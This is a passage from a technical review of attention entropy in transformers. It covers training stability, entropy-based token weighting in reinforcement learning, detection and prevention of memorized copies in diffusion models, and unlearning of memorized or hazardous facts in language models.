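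Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, trace both to the softmax function. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so it turns moderate differences between them into very large differences between weights. If N logits are independent draws from a normal distribution with a small variance v, the expected entropy is approximately

H ≈ ln N − v(N−1)/(2N)

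and it keeps falling as v grows. In a simulation with 200 tokens, where the maximum is 5.3 nats, entropy was 4.9 at a standard deviation of 1, 2.3 at 4, and 0.012 at 8.

One study compared softmax attention with two alternatives. QK-LayerNorm normalizes the queries and keys before taking their dot product, which limits the variance of the logits. ReLU kernel attention drops the exponential. It sets negative entries of the queries and keys to zero, then divides each dot product by the sum of the dot products in its row. Multiplying all the queries by ten therefore doesn't change the attention weights, because the factor cancels. In a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters, softmax attention lost entropy steadily while its gradients grew and its loss became unstable. Both alternatives kept entropy higher and trained smoothly.

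The same pattern appeared in a tiny transformer made only of attention layers, so collapse does not require the other parts of a large model. Hong and Lee measured how far this model's final loss rose above its best value, averaged over learning rates from 0.00001 to 10. The result was 2.30 for softmax, 2.18 for σReparam, 1.14 for QK-LayerNorm and 1.03 for ReLU kernel attention. σReparam barely improved on softmax, which seems to conflict with the earlier results. The tiny model used plain gradient descent, though, and the main argument for σReparam concerns adaptive optimizers.

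Hong and Lee use the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, to explain the growing gradients. The norm is 1 when every row is uniform and √N when every row puts all its weight on one token. An upper bound on the gradient of an attention layer includes this norm, so collapse raises the bound. The actual gradient can still be small, although the two grew together in their experiments.

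Low entropy does not always lead to a crash. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of collapse, both with entropy near zero. In benign collapse, each token attends almost entirely to itself, and training continues normally. In malignant collapse, the attention matrix is also low-rank, meaning that its rows are close to combinations of a few patterns, and the model usually crashes. An attention matrix in which every token attends only to itself has the maximum Frobenius norm, √N for N tokens, so the norm, like entropy, can't distinguish the two kinds.

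Qi and colleagues attribute the crashes to the product of the query and key matrices, whose strength becomes concentrated in a few directions. In one failed run, the product's spectral norm jumped to around 200,000. They limit the learning rate whenever an update is too large relative to the existing weights, which let them train vision transformers and GPT models without warmup. Their method stabilizes training without setting a target for entropy.

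Deep transformers can also suffer from rank collapse, in which the vectors of different tokens become nearly identical. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, altered attention using an idea from Hopfield networks, which are models of associative memory. Each layer applies softmax to a running average of its own logits and those of earlier layers:

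hₙ = α hₙ₋₁ + (1 − α) qₙKₙᵀ

With α = 0.5, this lowered the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model from 22.87 to 20.70 and that of a medium one from 20.85 to 19.61. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Masumura and Taki attribute the gains to less rank collapse. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) treats rank collapse and entropy collapse as separate problems, either of which can result from badly chosen initial weights.

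The Hopfield result is weak evidence on whether entropy collapse causes crashes, because a model can train stably and still have room to improve. Together, the experiments suggest that growth in the queries and keys causes both low entropy and instability. Low entropy is a useful warning sign of that growth, but a run with near-zero entropy can still be healthy.

### Choosing which tokens to learn from

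Attention entropy can also guide training without anyone trying to change the entropy itself. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes solutions to problems and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. The algorithm spreads that reward over all the tokens in the solution, although the model probably learns more from some tokens than from others. Li and colleagues used attention entropy to weight the tokens differently.

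In the main experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, on mathematics problems. For each token in a solution, they averaged its row of attention weights over all heads in layer 20 and calculated the normalized entropy of the result. They ranked the tokens within each solution by entropy and first trained on only the lowest or highest fifth. Training on low-entropy tokens was stable but did worse than training on all tokens. When they trained on high-entropy tokens, five of eight runs collapsed, often into very short answers.

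They then kept every token and varied its weight smoothly. The main schedule emphasizes low-entropy tokens at first and gradually shifts toward high-entropy ones. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and average accuracy over AIME and three other problem sets.

| Tokens used or emphasized | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally | 5.83 | 34.39 |
| Random fifth | 8.12 | 33.70 |
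| Lowest-entropy fifth only | 5.60 | 31.72 |
| Highest-entropy fifth only, all runs | 4.62 | 22.10 |
| Low entropy throughout | 5.78 | 34.25 |
| High entropy throughout | 5.59 | 35.76 |
| Low entropy first, then high | 9.75 | 37.15 |
| High entropy first, then low | 3.78 | 36.85 |

The main schedule improved the average by 2.76 points, well above the standard deviation of 0.77 across its three runs. The gain did not depend on using layer 20, since entropy from layer 8 gave an average of 37.40 and entropy from layer 31 gave 37.35. Li and colleagues also report improvements on two other Qwen models.

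The researchers tested several simpler explanations. Training on only the first fifth of each solution almost failed, and training on the last fifth did worse than using all tokens, so position alone doesn't reproduce the pattern. Training on the tokens where the model was least sure of the next word gave an average score of 34.35 but only 1.84 on AIME. Selecting tokens by loss also produced different training curves. Low-entropy training remained stable and high-entropy training remained fragile whether the researchers divided the loss by the number of selected tokens or by the number of all tokens.

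The evidence that the schedule's order matters is weaker. Li and colleagues argue that low-entropy tokens give the model a stable base for learning from the others. But the reverse order scored almost as well on average, and higher when AIME is excluded (47.87 against 46.28). AIME scores are low and hard to interpret, since even training on a random fifth of the tokens beat training on all of them there. The schedule comparison also has no control that shuffles the entropy scores among tokens, which would test whether the gain comes from entropy or just from uneven weights that change over time.

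*AEGPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to image-generating models. It uses the change in entropy since the start of training as a signal about each sample, and the current entropy as a signal about each generation step. In both cases, entropy helps determine how the model learns, but the training objective does not push attention to become sharper or more diffuse.

### Changing entropy while the model can adapt

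Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, trained a model to keep its entropy near a chosen value. The model was a value network, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring, and it learned from recorded data from simulated robot tasks. Without this control, larger transformers did worse. On one group of five tasks, the average success rate fell from 46 percent to 6 percent as the network grew, and attention entropy also fell.

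The method adds a term −αH to each layer's loss, which rewards higher entropy. The coefficient α rises when entropy is below a target and falls when it is above. Across 25 tasks, performance improved by 43 percent from the smallest network (0.4 million parameters) to the largest (26 million), whereas earlier methods got worse by an average of 10.6 percent. Removing the entropy term from the largest network substantially reduced its performance. Rewarding high entropy without a target also worked less well, so more diffuse attention isn't always better.

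This is the strongest evidence here that entropy can be used to influence training. The comparison without the entropy term shows that the term matters. It doesn't show that wider attention helps, because the term affects the queries and keys and, through them, everything else the network learns. Dong and colleagues' ablations did not include a version that, like QK-LayerNorm, limits the logits without targeting entropy.

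Training can also counteract a change in entropy. Cutting the temperature to 0.1 has the same immediate effect on attention as multiplying the query matrix by ten, so later updates can undo it by shrinking the queries or keys. The vision transformer may have recovered from the cut at epoch 50 this way. The entropy term in TQL is harder to counteract because it acts at every step. In either case, the final behavior reflects both the change in entropy and the model's adjustment to it, whereas a model with fixed weights can't adjust.

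## Memorized images in text-to-image models

A text-to-image model sometimes produces a near copy of a picture from its training data. Such copies raise copyright and privacy problems, as memorized text does in language models. Comparing every output with the whole training set is too slow for routine use, so researchers have looked for signs of copying inside the model. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed attempt to use attention entropy to detect copying. It also changed the model's attention to prevent copying.

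### How the prompt steers the image

Most of the experiments use versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model. Training adds random noise to images and teaches a network to predict that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of about 50 steps. The early steps determine the main content, and the late steps mostly refine it. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which it decodes at the end.

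Cross-attention connects the image to the prompt. In each of 16 layers, every position in the image supplies a query, and the prompt's tokens supply the keys and values. Each row of attention weights therefore shows how much one position in the image uses each token.

The text encoder puts a begin token before the prompt, and an end token and padding after it. Because the encoder processes text from left to right, the begin token contains no information about the prompt, while the end and padding tokens, which Ren and colleagues call summary tokens, can contain information about all of it. For ordinary prompts, the begin token is an attention sink that receives more than 80 percent of the attention at every step, and its share grows as the image takes shape.

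### Which way entropy moves

Ren and colleagues compared 500 ordinary prompts with prompts known to trigger copies of training images, which Ryan Webster had collected in 2023. With the memorized prompts, attention concentrated on a few "trigger" tokens and mostly shifted away from the begin token. In the late steps, entropy was higher for memorized images than for ordinary ones, because attention for ordinary images was by then even more concentrated, on the begin token, which contains nothing about the prompt.

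A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that for an ordinary image, the begin token has an attention weight of 0.9 and ten other tokens have 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.56 nats. Suppose that for a memorized image, the begin token has 0.2 and two trigger tokens have 0.5 and 0.3. The entropy is higher, at 1.03 nats, although only three tokens receive any attention. If the begin token is left out and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the order reverses, with 2.30 nats for the ordinary image and 0.66 for the memorized one. High entropy here mainly reflects reduced attention to the begin token.

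Whether memorized or ordinary images have higher attention entropy also depends on the step and the model. At the first step in Stable Diffusion 1.4, ordinary images had higher entropy, probably because the model was still gathering information from many words. In version 2.0, memorized images had higher entropy even in the early steps.

Webster's collection includes three types of memorization. In matching memorization, a prompt reproduces the one training image it originally described. In retrieval memorization, a prompt reproduces several training images. In template memorization, a group of similar prompts produces close variants of training images, with different colors or styles. Matching prompts drew more attention to the summary tokens, which can identify a whole prompt, while the other two types relied more on words the prompts had in common. For all three types, both the attention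 on summary tokens and the entropy calculated from those tokens alone fell more slowly over the steps than they did for ordinary images.

To check that the trigger tokens matter, Ren and colleagues regenerated images while blocking tokens one at a time, starting with the least attended and always keeping the begin token. Memorized images hardly changed even with 60 percent of the tokens blocked, while ordinary images changed much sooner. Once more than 90 percent were blocked, the memorized images changed quickly. The memorized images therefore depended on a few heavily attended tokens, even though attention entropy was high.

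### Two entropy scores

Ren and colleagues turned these findings into two detection scores. One averages over the last fifth of the steps:

D = average of Eₜ + average of |Sₜ − S_T|

Eₜ is the attention entropy at step t, after averaging the weights over all layers, heads and image positions. Sₜ is the part of that entropy that comes from the summary tokens, and T is the first step. As written, the second term seems to work against the first. A memorized image should have a high Eₜ, but its Sₜ changes more slowly, which makes the second term smaller.

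The other score is the entropy of the fourth layer at the first step. This layer separated memorized from ordinary images that early in both versions of the model, though not every layer does. The score is available before any image has formed, so a service could use it to avoid generating a copy.

Both scores did very well in the original tests. The late-step score had an AUROC above 0.999 on version 1.4 and 0.978 on version 2.0, while the one-layer score had 0.993 and 0.997. At a false-positive rate of 3 percent, the one-layer score detected about 98 percent of memorized prompts in both versions. However, GPT-4 had written all the ordinary prompts, so they may have been unusually alike.

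### How the scores fared in later comparisons

The main alternative to entropy for detecting memorization measures how much the prompt changes Stable Diffusion's predictions. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. Wen and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an unusually large difference indicates memorization, because the prompt is pushing the image strongly toward one particular result.

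Jeon, Kim and No (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, explain why this works. A diffusion model implicitly assigns a probability to every possible image, and a memorized image sits on a narrow peak. Let s be the gradient of the log-probability, which the model's noise prediction estimates, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. For a normal distribution,

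E‖s‖² = −tr(H)

so a large gradient goes with a sharp peak. The difference between the two noise predictions then measures how much the prompt sharpens the landscape. Jeon and colleagues' own score multiplies this difference by the corresponding difference in curvature, which gives extra weight to the sharpest directions and helps at the first step, when the landscape is still smooth.

In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how far the image moves at each step and compare that distance with the normal range for 50 ordinary prompts. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) look for the heads whose attention changes most when the prompt is removed. Both groups also test an entropy score. The table gives AUROC for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with one image per prompt and, in parentheses, the share of memorized prompts detected at a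 false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Score | Jeon and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, late steps | 0.606 (0%) | 0.966 (62%) | – |
| Entropy, one layer at first step | 0.846 (12%) | – | – |
| Entropy, version not specified | – | – | 0.957 (43%) |
| Difference in noise predictions | 0.983 (95%) | 0.983 (91%) | 0.943 (34%) |
| Sharpness of the landscape | 0.987 (91%) | 0.978 (85%) | 0.990 (83%) |
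| Size of each step's change | – | 0.986 (90%) | – |
| Heads most affected by the prompt | – | – | 0.984 (78%) |

The figures in parentheses matter more in practice, because most prompts don't trigger copies. If one prompt in 1,000 triggered a copy, a detector that caught 62 percent of those prompts at a 1 percent false-positive rate would raise about 16 false alarms for every correct one. Entropy does much worse by this standard than its AUROC suggests. On version 2.0, the one-layer score had an AUROC of 0.848 in Jeon and colleagues' test but detected no memorized prompts at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

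The late-step score's AUROC ranges from 0.606 to above 0.999 on the same model. Jeon and colleagues attribute their low figure to more varied ordinary prompts, which included photo captions, prompts from an online gallery, descriptions of video-game monsters and text from GPT-4. That can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues also mixed captions, gallery prompts and GPT-4 text, ran the official code, and got 0.966. The monster descriptions might account for much of the gap, or the two groups may have implemented the score differently. The sampling method probably doesn't explain the gap, since Huang and colleagues got 0.944 with Jeon and colleagues' sampler, averaging over eight images per prompt.

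*Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) repeats the low accuracy figures for entropy from Jeon and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for them. In its own speed measurements, for ten prompts, the one-layer entropy score took 0.05 seconds, the difference in noise predictions 0.40, the paper's new score 1.10 and the sharpness score 5.40. The new score reached an AUROC of 0.994, with 94 percent detection at a 1 percent false-positive rate. It combines the size of the noise difference with its direction, because near the end of generation the log-probability landscape is much steeper in some directions than in others.

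Generating several images per prompt and averaging the scores generally improves competing scores more than entropy. With four images instead of one, the sharpness score in Jeon and colleagues' test rose from 0.987 to 0.998, while the one-layer entropy score fell from 0.846 to 0.839. Averaging cancels errors from the random starting noise, so entropy's errors probably depend more on the prompt. Ordinary prompts differ in how much they draw attention away from the begin token, for reasons unrelated to copying.

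The rival scores' results also depend on the test. The difference in noise predictions detected 91 to 95 percent of memorized prompts in two comparisons but only 34 percent in Lian and colleagues' test, where it did worse than entropy. On version 2.0 it did better than entropy, detecting 21 percent against 11. Entropy takes little compute and does provide information about memorization, but it is a poor choice where false alarms are a serious problem.

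### Changing attention to prevent copying

Ren and colleagues also intervened on attention while the model generated images. They blocked the summary tokens and multiplied the begin token's logit by a factor C. For N tokens, of which the last S are summary tokens, the logits become

(C a₁, a₂, …, a_{N−S}, −∞, …, −∞)

When a₁ is positive and C is above 1, the begin token gains weight. The other prompt tokens all lose the same proportion of their weight, so this part of the method doesn't single out the trigger tokens.

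With C between 1.1 and 1.25, the similarity between generated and training images fell from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3, on a scale where identical images score 1. Image quality improved slightly by the usual measure, probably because the outputs became more varied. Blocking the summary tokens without rescaling, or rescaling without blocking, left some copies. Raising C to 2 without blocking prevented them but sometimes lost details from the prompt, such as a celebrity's identity.

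This shows that changing attention can reduce copying, but not that changing attention entropy does. The rescaling can raise or lower entropy. In the earlier example with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, increasing the begin token's weight raises entropy until the weight reaches about 0.34, then lowers it. Ren and colleagues report how similar the images were after the intervention, but not how the entropy changed.

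They used entropy more directly when fine-tuning a model on 200 images repeated 50 times each, mixed with 20,000 others. At each training step, they dropped examples whose attention entropy was above a threshold, so entropy served only to select training data. The outputs' similarity to the repeated images fell to about 0.2, with little effect on how well they matched their prompts and no extra training time.

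Huang and colleagues tested the attention method under more realistic conditions, applying it only when the entropy detector flagged a prompt. The share of memorized prompts that produced copies fell from 57 to 29 percent. Their own method, which holds each step within its normal range, reduced the share to zero, but the images matched the prompts less well. On a fine-tuned model, Ren and colleagues' method gave the same reported results as no mitigation, most likely because the detector flagged no prompts and the mitigation never ran.

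### Spread of attention or particular heads

Averaging attention over all heads, as the late-step score does, could hide a strong signal in a few of them. Lian and colleagues calculated a separate score for each head by comparing its attention with the prompt (A₁) and with an empty prompt (A₀):

score = 1 − cos(A₁, A₀)

The cosine is 1 when the two patterns are identical, so a high score means the prompt redirects the head's attention, whether or not its entropy changes.

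For memorized images, a few heads in the first four layers had much higher scores than the rest. Scores for ordinary images were more even, and in deeper layers the two kinds of image had similar scores. Lian and colleagues then weakened the output of three heads in each early layer. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads greatly reduced copying, weakening three random heads reduced it moderately, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect.

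The full method removes only part of a head's output instead of switching the head off. It compares the output with and without the prompt, then removes the component in the direction of the difference. The table shows the effect in different layers. Similarity is to the training image, so lower is better. Prompt match is a CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, so higher is better.

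| Layers treated | Similarity, v1.4 | Prompt match, v1.4 | Similarity, v2.0 | Prompt match, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 | 0.631 | 0.295 |
| 1–4 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.266 | 0.273 |
| 5–8 | 0.426 | 0.269 | 0.398 | 0.267 |
| 9–12 | 0.441 | 0.293 | 0.617 | 0.259 |
| 13–16 | 0.396 | 0.297 | 0.626 | 0.292 |
| 5–16 | 0.218 | 0.193 | 0.370 | 0.235 |
| All | 0.069 | 0.174 | 0.146 | 0.221 |

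Treating the first four layers reduced copying more than treating the other twelve, and weakened the match with the prompt less. The paper's title still overstates the findings. Treating only the later layers more than halved similarity in version 1.4, and treating layers 5 to 8 alone had a substantial effect in version 2.0. A change in an early layer also passes through every later one, as Lian and colleagues point out, so its large effect doesn't prove that the early layers store the image. The heads involved are also not so few, since the method treats three of the eight heads per layer in version 1.4.

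The method reduced image quality moderately. Switching the same heads off gave the same similarity in version 1.4 but a lower prompt match, 0.248 instead of 0.259. At its closest setting, Ren and colleagues' attention method did worse on both measures, with a similarity of 0.179 and a prompt match of 0.247. On 500 ordinary prompts, treating the heads barely changed prompt match or image quality, so a service could leave the method on without a detector. There is little evidence for newer models. In Stable Diffusion 3, only 32 of the 500 prompts still triggered copying, and the method reduced similarity from 0.337 to 0.222, about the same as adding random words to the prompt (0.225).

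These results suggest that copying depends more on what particular heads do than on how widely they spread their attention. The method reduces copying without directly changing the entropy of a head's attention weights, because it edits the head's output after the head has computed those weights. But spread could still contribute to copying, because removing a head's output removes the effects of both where it attends and how widely. Shuffling the weights within the same heads would help separate these effects, but Lian and colleagues did not run that test.

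## Removing memorized facts from language models

A language model can repeat personal details, copyrighted passages or dangerous technical information from its training data. The surest remedy is to retrain it without those texts, but that costs too much to do for every removal request. Researchers therefore try to change an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them, which they call unlearning. Most methods for preventing copied images act while the image is being generated, whereas unlearning usually changes the model's weights.

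Zare Zade and colleagues use attention entropy to remove memorized facts. They raise the attention temperature in a copy of the model until the copy loses the facts, then train the original to match the copy's outputs.

### Attention smoothing step by step

The method needs a forget set, which contains the facts to remove, and a retain set of material the model should still know. It copies the model and raises the attention temperature in every head of the copy, leaving all other parts alone. This copy is the teacher, and it stays fixed. The original model is the student. On the forget set, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word, while a second loss preserves its other abilities:

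L = λ · KL(teacher ‖ student) + L_retain

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, and λ sets its weight (0.1 in the main tests). The second term trains the student on the retain set, either to give the correct answers or to keep its original predictions. The finished student runs at the normal temperature, because a raised temperature would affect every answer, including those the model should still get right.

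To choose the temperature, Zare Zade and colleagues doubled it until the teacher produced gibberish, which almost always happened above 4. They then searched below that limit for values at which the teacher lost the facts but still produced coherent text. The usable range was typically 2 to 3, and they used 2.3 for the main tests and 2.0 to 2.7 for the others.

### Factual words and function words

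The method works only if the teacher loses facts before it loses grammar. To check this, Zare Zade and colleagues gave the teacher questions with their true answers and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer word. They used GPT-4o to mark the factual words, such as a profession or a book title. As the temperature rose, the probability of factual words fell much faster than that of the remaining "function" words. Raising the temperature only in layers 6 to 8 produced the same pattern.

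However, the two groups of words also differ in other ways. GPT-4o had instructions to leave out an author's name unless the question asked for it, so the function words seem to include names the model could copy from the question. Function words also depend less on distant text. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) reports that a language model used only about the last 10 words to predict words such as "the", while more distant text helped it predict nouns and verbs. Anything that makes the question harder for the model to read would therefore hurt its prediction of factual words more, even if the stored facts were intact.

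Zare Zade and colleagues also prove that some range of temperatures removes facts while keeping the text fluent, but they assume most of this conclusion. They assume that factual words need concentrated attention and that function words don't. They also assume, without deriving it, that the last fact disappears at a lower temperature than the one at which grammar starts to degrade.

### Results

The main test is TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is first trained on the full set, and the unlearning method then has to remove what it learned about 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. Forget efficacy combines five measures on the forgotten authors, including the probability of the true answer, the output's overlap with that answer's wording, and the variety of words in the output, which is low for repetitive gibberish. Model utility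 combines similar measures on the other invented authors, real authors and general knowledge. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and are harmonic means, so one bad measure pulls the whole score down.

The table compares attention smoothing with three other methods. NPO treats the true answers as examples of bad output. Maximum output entropy trains the model to spread probability as evenly as possible over the possible next words. IDK+AP trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, and penalizes it for refusing other questions.

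| Method | Utility, 5% forgotten | Forget efficacy, 5% | Utility, 10% forgotten | Forget efficacy, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.85 | 3.19 | 75.85 | 3.19 |
| NPO | 57.70 | 73.35 | 57.00 | 70.37 |
| Maximum output entropy | 74.43 | 70.44 | 73.84 | 44.29 |
| IDK+AP | 75.23 | 60.88 | 74.24 | 61.27 |
| Attention smoothing | 74.18 | 77.84 | 73.27 | 78.16 |
| Attention smoothing, teacher changed in layers 6–8 only | 72.39 | 77.49 | 70.89 | 76.90 |

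Attention smoothing has about the same utility as IDK+AP and a much higher forget efficacy. The exact temperature matters little. With 5 percent of authors forgotten, attention smoothing's forget efficacy was at least 14 points higher than IDK+AP's at every temperature tested from 2.0 to 3.0.

The individual measures explain the gap. With 10 percent forgotten, the IDK+AP model refuses to answer but still gives the words of the true answer an average probability of 69 percent, compared with 13 percent after attention smoothing. Maximum output entropy lowers that probability to 1 percent and leaves less of the true wording, but it scores only 44 because its outputs are so repetitive. Without the measure of word variety, it would score about 96 and attention smoothing about 80. The ranking therefore depends on how important fluent answers are.

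The fluent answers are also false. Asked to name an author born in Astana on a certain date, the model names someone else as confidently as it would have named the right person. Fluent output that is false or unsupported is called a hallucination. When Zare Zade and colleagues combined their method with IDK+AP so that the model refused to answer instead, forget efficacy rose to 86.77 and utility to 75.61 with 10 percent forgotten.

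Attention smoothing had only a small advantage over IDK+AP when the task was to forget real people whom Llama 3 8B had already memorized facts about. It scored 79.60 on forget efficacy and 55.76 on utility, compared with 78.04 and 52.76 for IDK+AP. But it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 75.5 to 68.8 percent, while IDK+AP lowered it only to 73.2 percent.

MUSE, a test for removing copyrighted texts, allows a comparison with a model retrained without those texts. In the table, lower scores are better for the forgotten texts, ideally close to the retrained model's, and higher scores are better for the retained texts.

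| Model | News: forgotten wording | News: forgotten facts | News: retained facts | Books: forgotten wording | Books: forgotten facts | Books: retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained without the texts | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 | 14.4 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| NPO | 33.0 | 56.2 | 49.3 | 54.4 | 36.7 | 61.4 |
| Attention smoothing | 8.8 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 5.3 | 28.6 | 62.5 |

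On the news articles, attention smoothing removed the exact wording more thoroughly than the facts. The model's recall of the facts fell only a little over halfway to the level of the retrained model. On the books, smoothing removed both, but a test of whether a text was in the training data still worked almost as well as before. The leakage score from this test went from −57.3 to −51.0, where 0 would match the retrained model.

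The last test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, attention smoothing reduced accuracy from 64.3 to 32.1 percent in biology and from 44.8 to 31.7 percent in cybersecurity. Guessing would give 25 percent in both. Accuracy on general knowledge fell by only one point. RMU, an earlier method, did about as well, reducing accuracy to 31.2 percent in biology and 28.2 percent in cybersecurity. RMU does not smooth attention. It pushes the model's internal vectors toward a random direction whenever the model processes hazardous text.

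### Does diffuse attention remove the facts?

The student's attention may not become diffuse like the teacher's, because training rewards the student for matching the teacher's outputs, which it can do by changing any of its weights. It could make its attention more diffuse by shrinking its queries, but this would also affect the retain set, where the second loss penalizes changes. Zare Zade and colleagues did not measure the student's attention entropy.

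In the WMDP test, the student learned to match the teacher's internal vectors at layer 7, and training updated only the MLPs in layers 5 to 7. MLPs are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, between the attention steps. Attention up to the first edited MLP must therefore be exactly as sharp as before training, and later attention could change only because its inputs did.

Disturbing the teacher in ways other than diffusing its attention may also work. The paper has no control for this, such as a teacher with shuffled attention weights or one with enough random noise to harm function words as much as attention smoothing does. RMU's similar results on WMDP suggest that the choice of disturbance matters little, though RMU differs from attention smoothing in other ways.

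In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) found similar results after damaging eight language models in seven ways, including adding noise to the weights, removing neurons or layers, and standard compression. Tasks with short answers failed in nearly the same order under the four random kinds of damage (median correlation of 0.90). Among facts that the intact model knew, those with rarer answers tended to disappear first under all seven kinds. But knowledge of the capitals of well-known countries survived longer than most other abilities, so facts were not always the most fragile.

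Disturbing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while running, has a similar effect. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that rounding activations to four bits mostly removed correct answers that few other models gave. Random noise of the same strength removed even more. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that pruning more than 30 percent of a model's weights harmed factual recall, but the model could still answer from evidence in the prompt.

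Editing only the MLPs can also impair factual recall while sparing some other abilities. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues removed the parts of the MLP weights that least affect the model's average loss over a large sample of text. The model then recited less of its training text and got worse at factual recall and arithmetic, but it could still reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text.

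Heavy damage can reverse which abilities decline most. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) examines models that send each token to a few of many specialized MLPs, called experts. When Qwen3-30B-A3B used six experts per token instead of eight, its scores fell more on knowledge questions than on mathematics and code. With only two, it kept 60.4 percent of its score on knowledge questions but 13.5 percent on mathematics and code. The question format may explain some of this difference, because the knowledge questions offered short candidate answers, and Wang and Bagci found that damage impairs choosing an answer less than writing one.

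The invented authors in TOFU appear only in the fine-tuning data, so the model's knowledge of them may be especially fragile. Repeated training on the same 4,000 answers could instead have made that knowledge more secure. Either way, the faster loss of factual words doesn't show that facts depend on sharp attention more than on other parts of the model.

### Whether the facts can come back

Zare Zade and colleagues did not test whether the facts return after further training. This matters if a developer releases the model's weights, because anyone could then train it on a few related texts.

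In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show why matching a teacher's outputs may not be enough to remove a skill. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an identical teacher on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the teacher until their outputs were almost the same. When they later trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the teacher. They also trained a student from random weights to match the same teacher, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. They found the same pattern when the skill to forget was multiplication and division.

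The student in attention smoothing also starts from weights that contain the facts, and its teacher is less ideal because it is a disturbed copy of the same model. The facts are therefore likely to return quickly, although forgetting a language is a much larger task than forgetting 20 authors. Mixing random noise into the student's weights before it learns from the teacher might help. Lee and colleagues found that this slows relearning and takes 60 to 80 percent of the compute needed to train from scratch, but nobody seems to have tried it with attention smoothing.

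RMU, the closest competing method for removing hazardous knowledge, does poorly on such tests. According to *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a Llama 3.1 8B model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the WMDP questions after modest retraining. Some other models in the test regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that models treated with related methods fully recovered the lost knowledge after training on a few relevant texts. Training on biology even brought back knowledge of cybersecurity.

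### Bypassing attention

Researchers can also change attention directly in the model that people use. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, replaced the attention weights in chosen layers so that each token attended only to itself. This lowers the entropy of every attention row in those layers to 0, whereas smoothing raises entropy.

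Researchers tested two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, on passages the models had largely memorized, using 15,000 for each model family. Each model saw the beginning of a passage and had to continue it word for word. Bypassing attention in a single layer in the last quarter of the network often reduced exact recitation sharply, with little loss on five tests of language and reasoning. This effect was weaker in larger models. Bypassing attention throughout the last quarter nearly eliminated exact recitation, with some loss on the five tests. Bypassing it in an early layer made the model incoherent.

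Menta and colleagues derive a bound on how far bypassing one layer can move the vector of the last token:

‖v′ − v‖ ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) · M · (1 − α) + e

Here v and v′ are the layer's outputs with and without normal attention, and α is the attention the last token normally gives itself. M is the largest distance between the last token's vector and any other token's, W is a linear approximation of the MLP, and e is the error of that approximation. Every later layer can amplify the difference between v and v′, which may be why changes to early layers do more harm. But an upper bound can't establish this, since the actual differences may be much smaller.

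Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt because one wrong word counts as a failure, so Menta and colleagues counted individual matching words as well. That count also fell. But they always had the model pick its most likely next word, so other ways of prompting might still extract the text. They did not bypass the MLPs for comparison, and none of their five tests requires the model to write down a fact from memory. The results show that late attention helps with recitation, but not that it stores the text or that bypassing it removes facts.

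Recitation falls when attention in late layers is limited to a single token, which gives it low entropy. It also fell on MUSE after training on a teacher with diffuse, high-entropy attention, so neither low nor high entropy seems necessary. Both changes reduce the weight on the tokens that the model normally uses, which may be why recitation falls.

### Guessing and recalling

A model may complete a passage correctly without having memorized it. If a list counts upward or a line of code repeats, the beginning is enough to predict the rest. A common taxonomy from 2024 therefore sorts recited passages into three groups: those that follow a template, those that occur more than five times in the training data, and all others, which the model seems to have memorized after seeing them only a few times.

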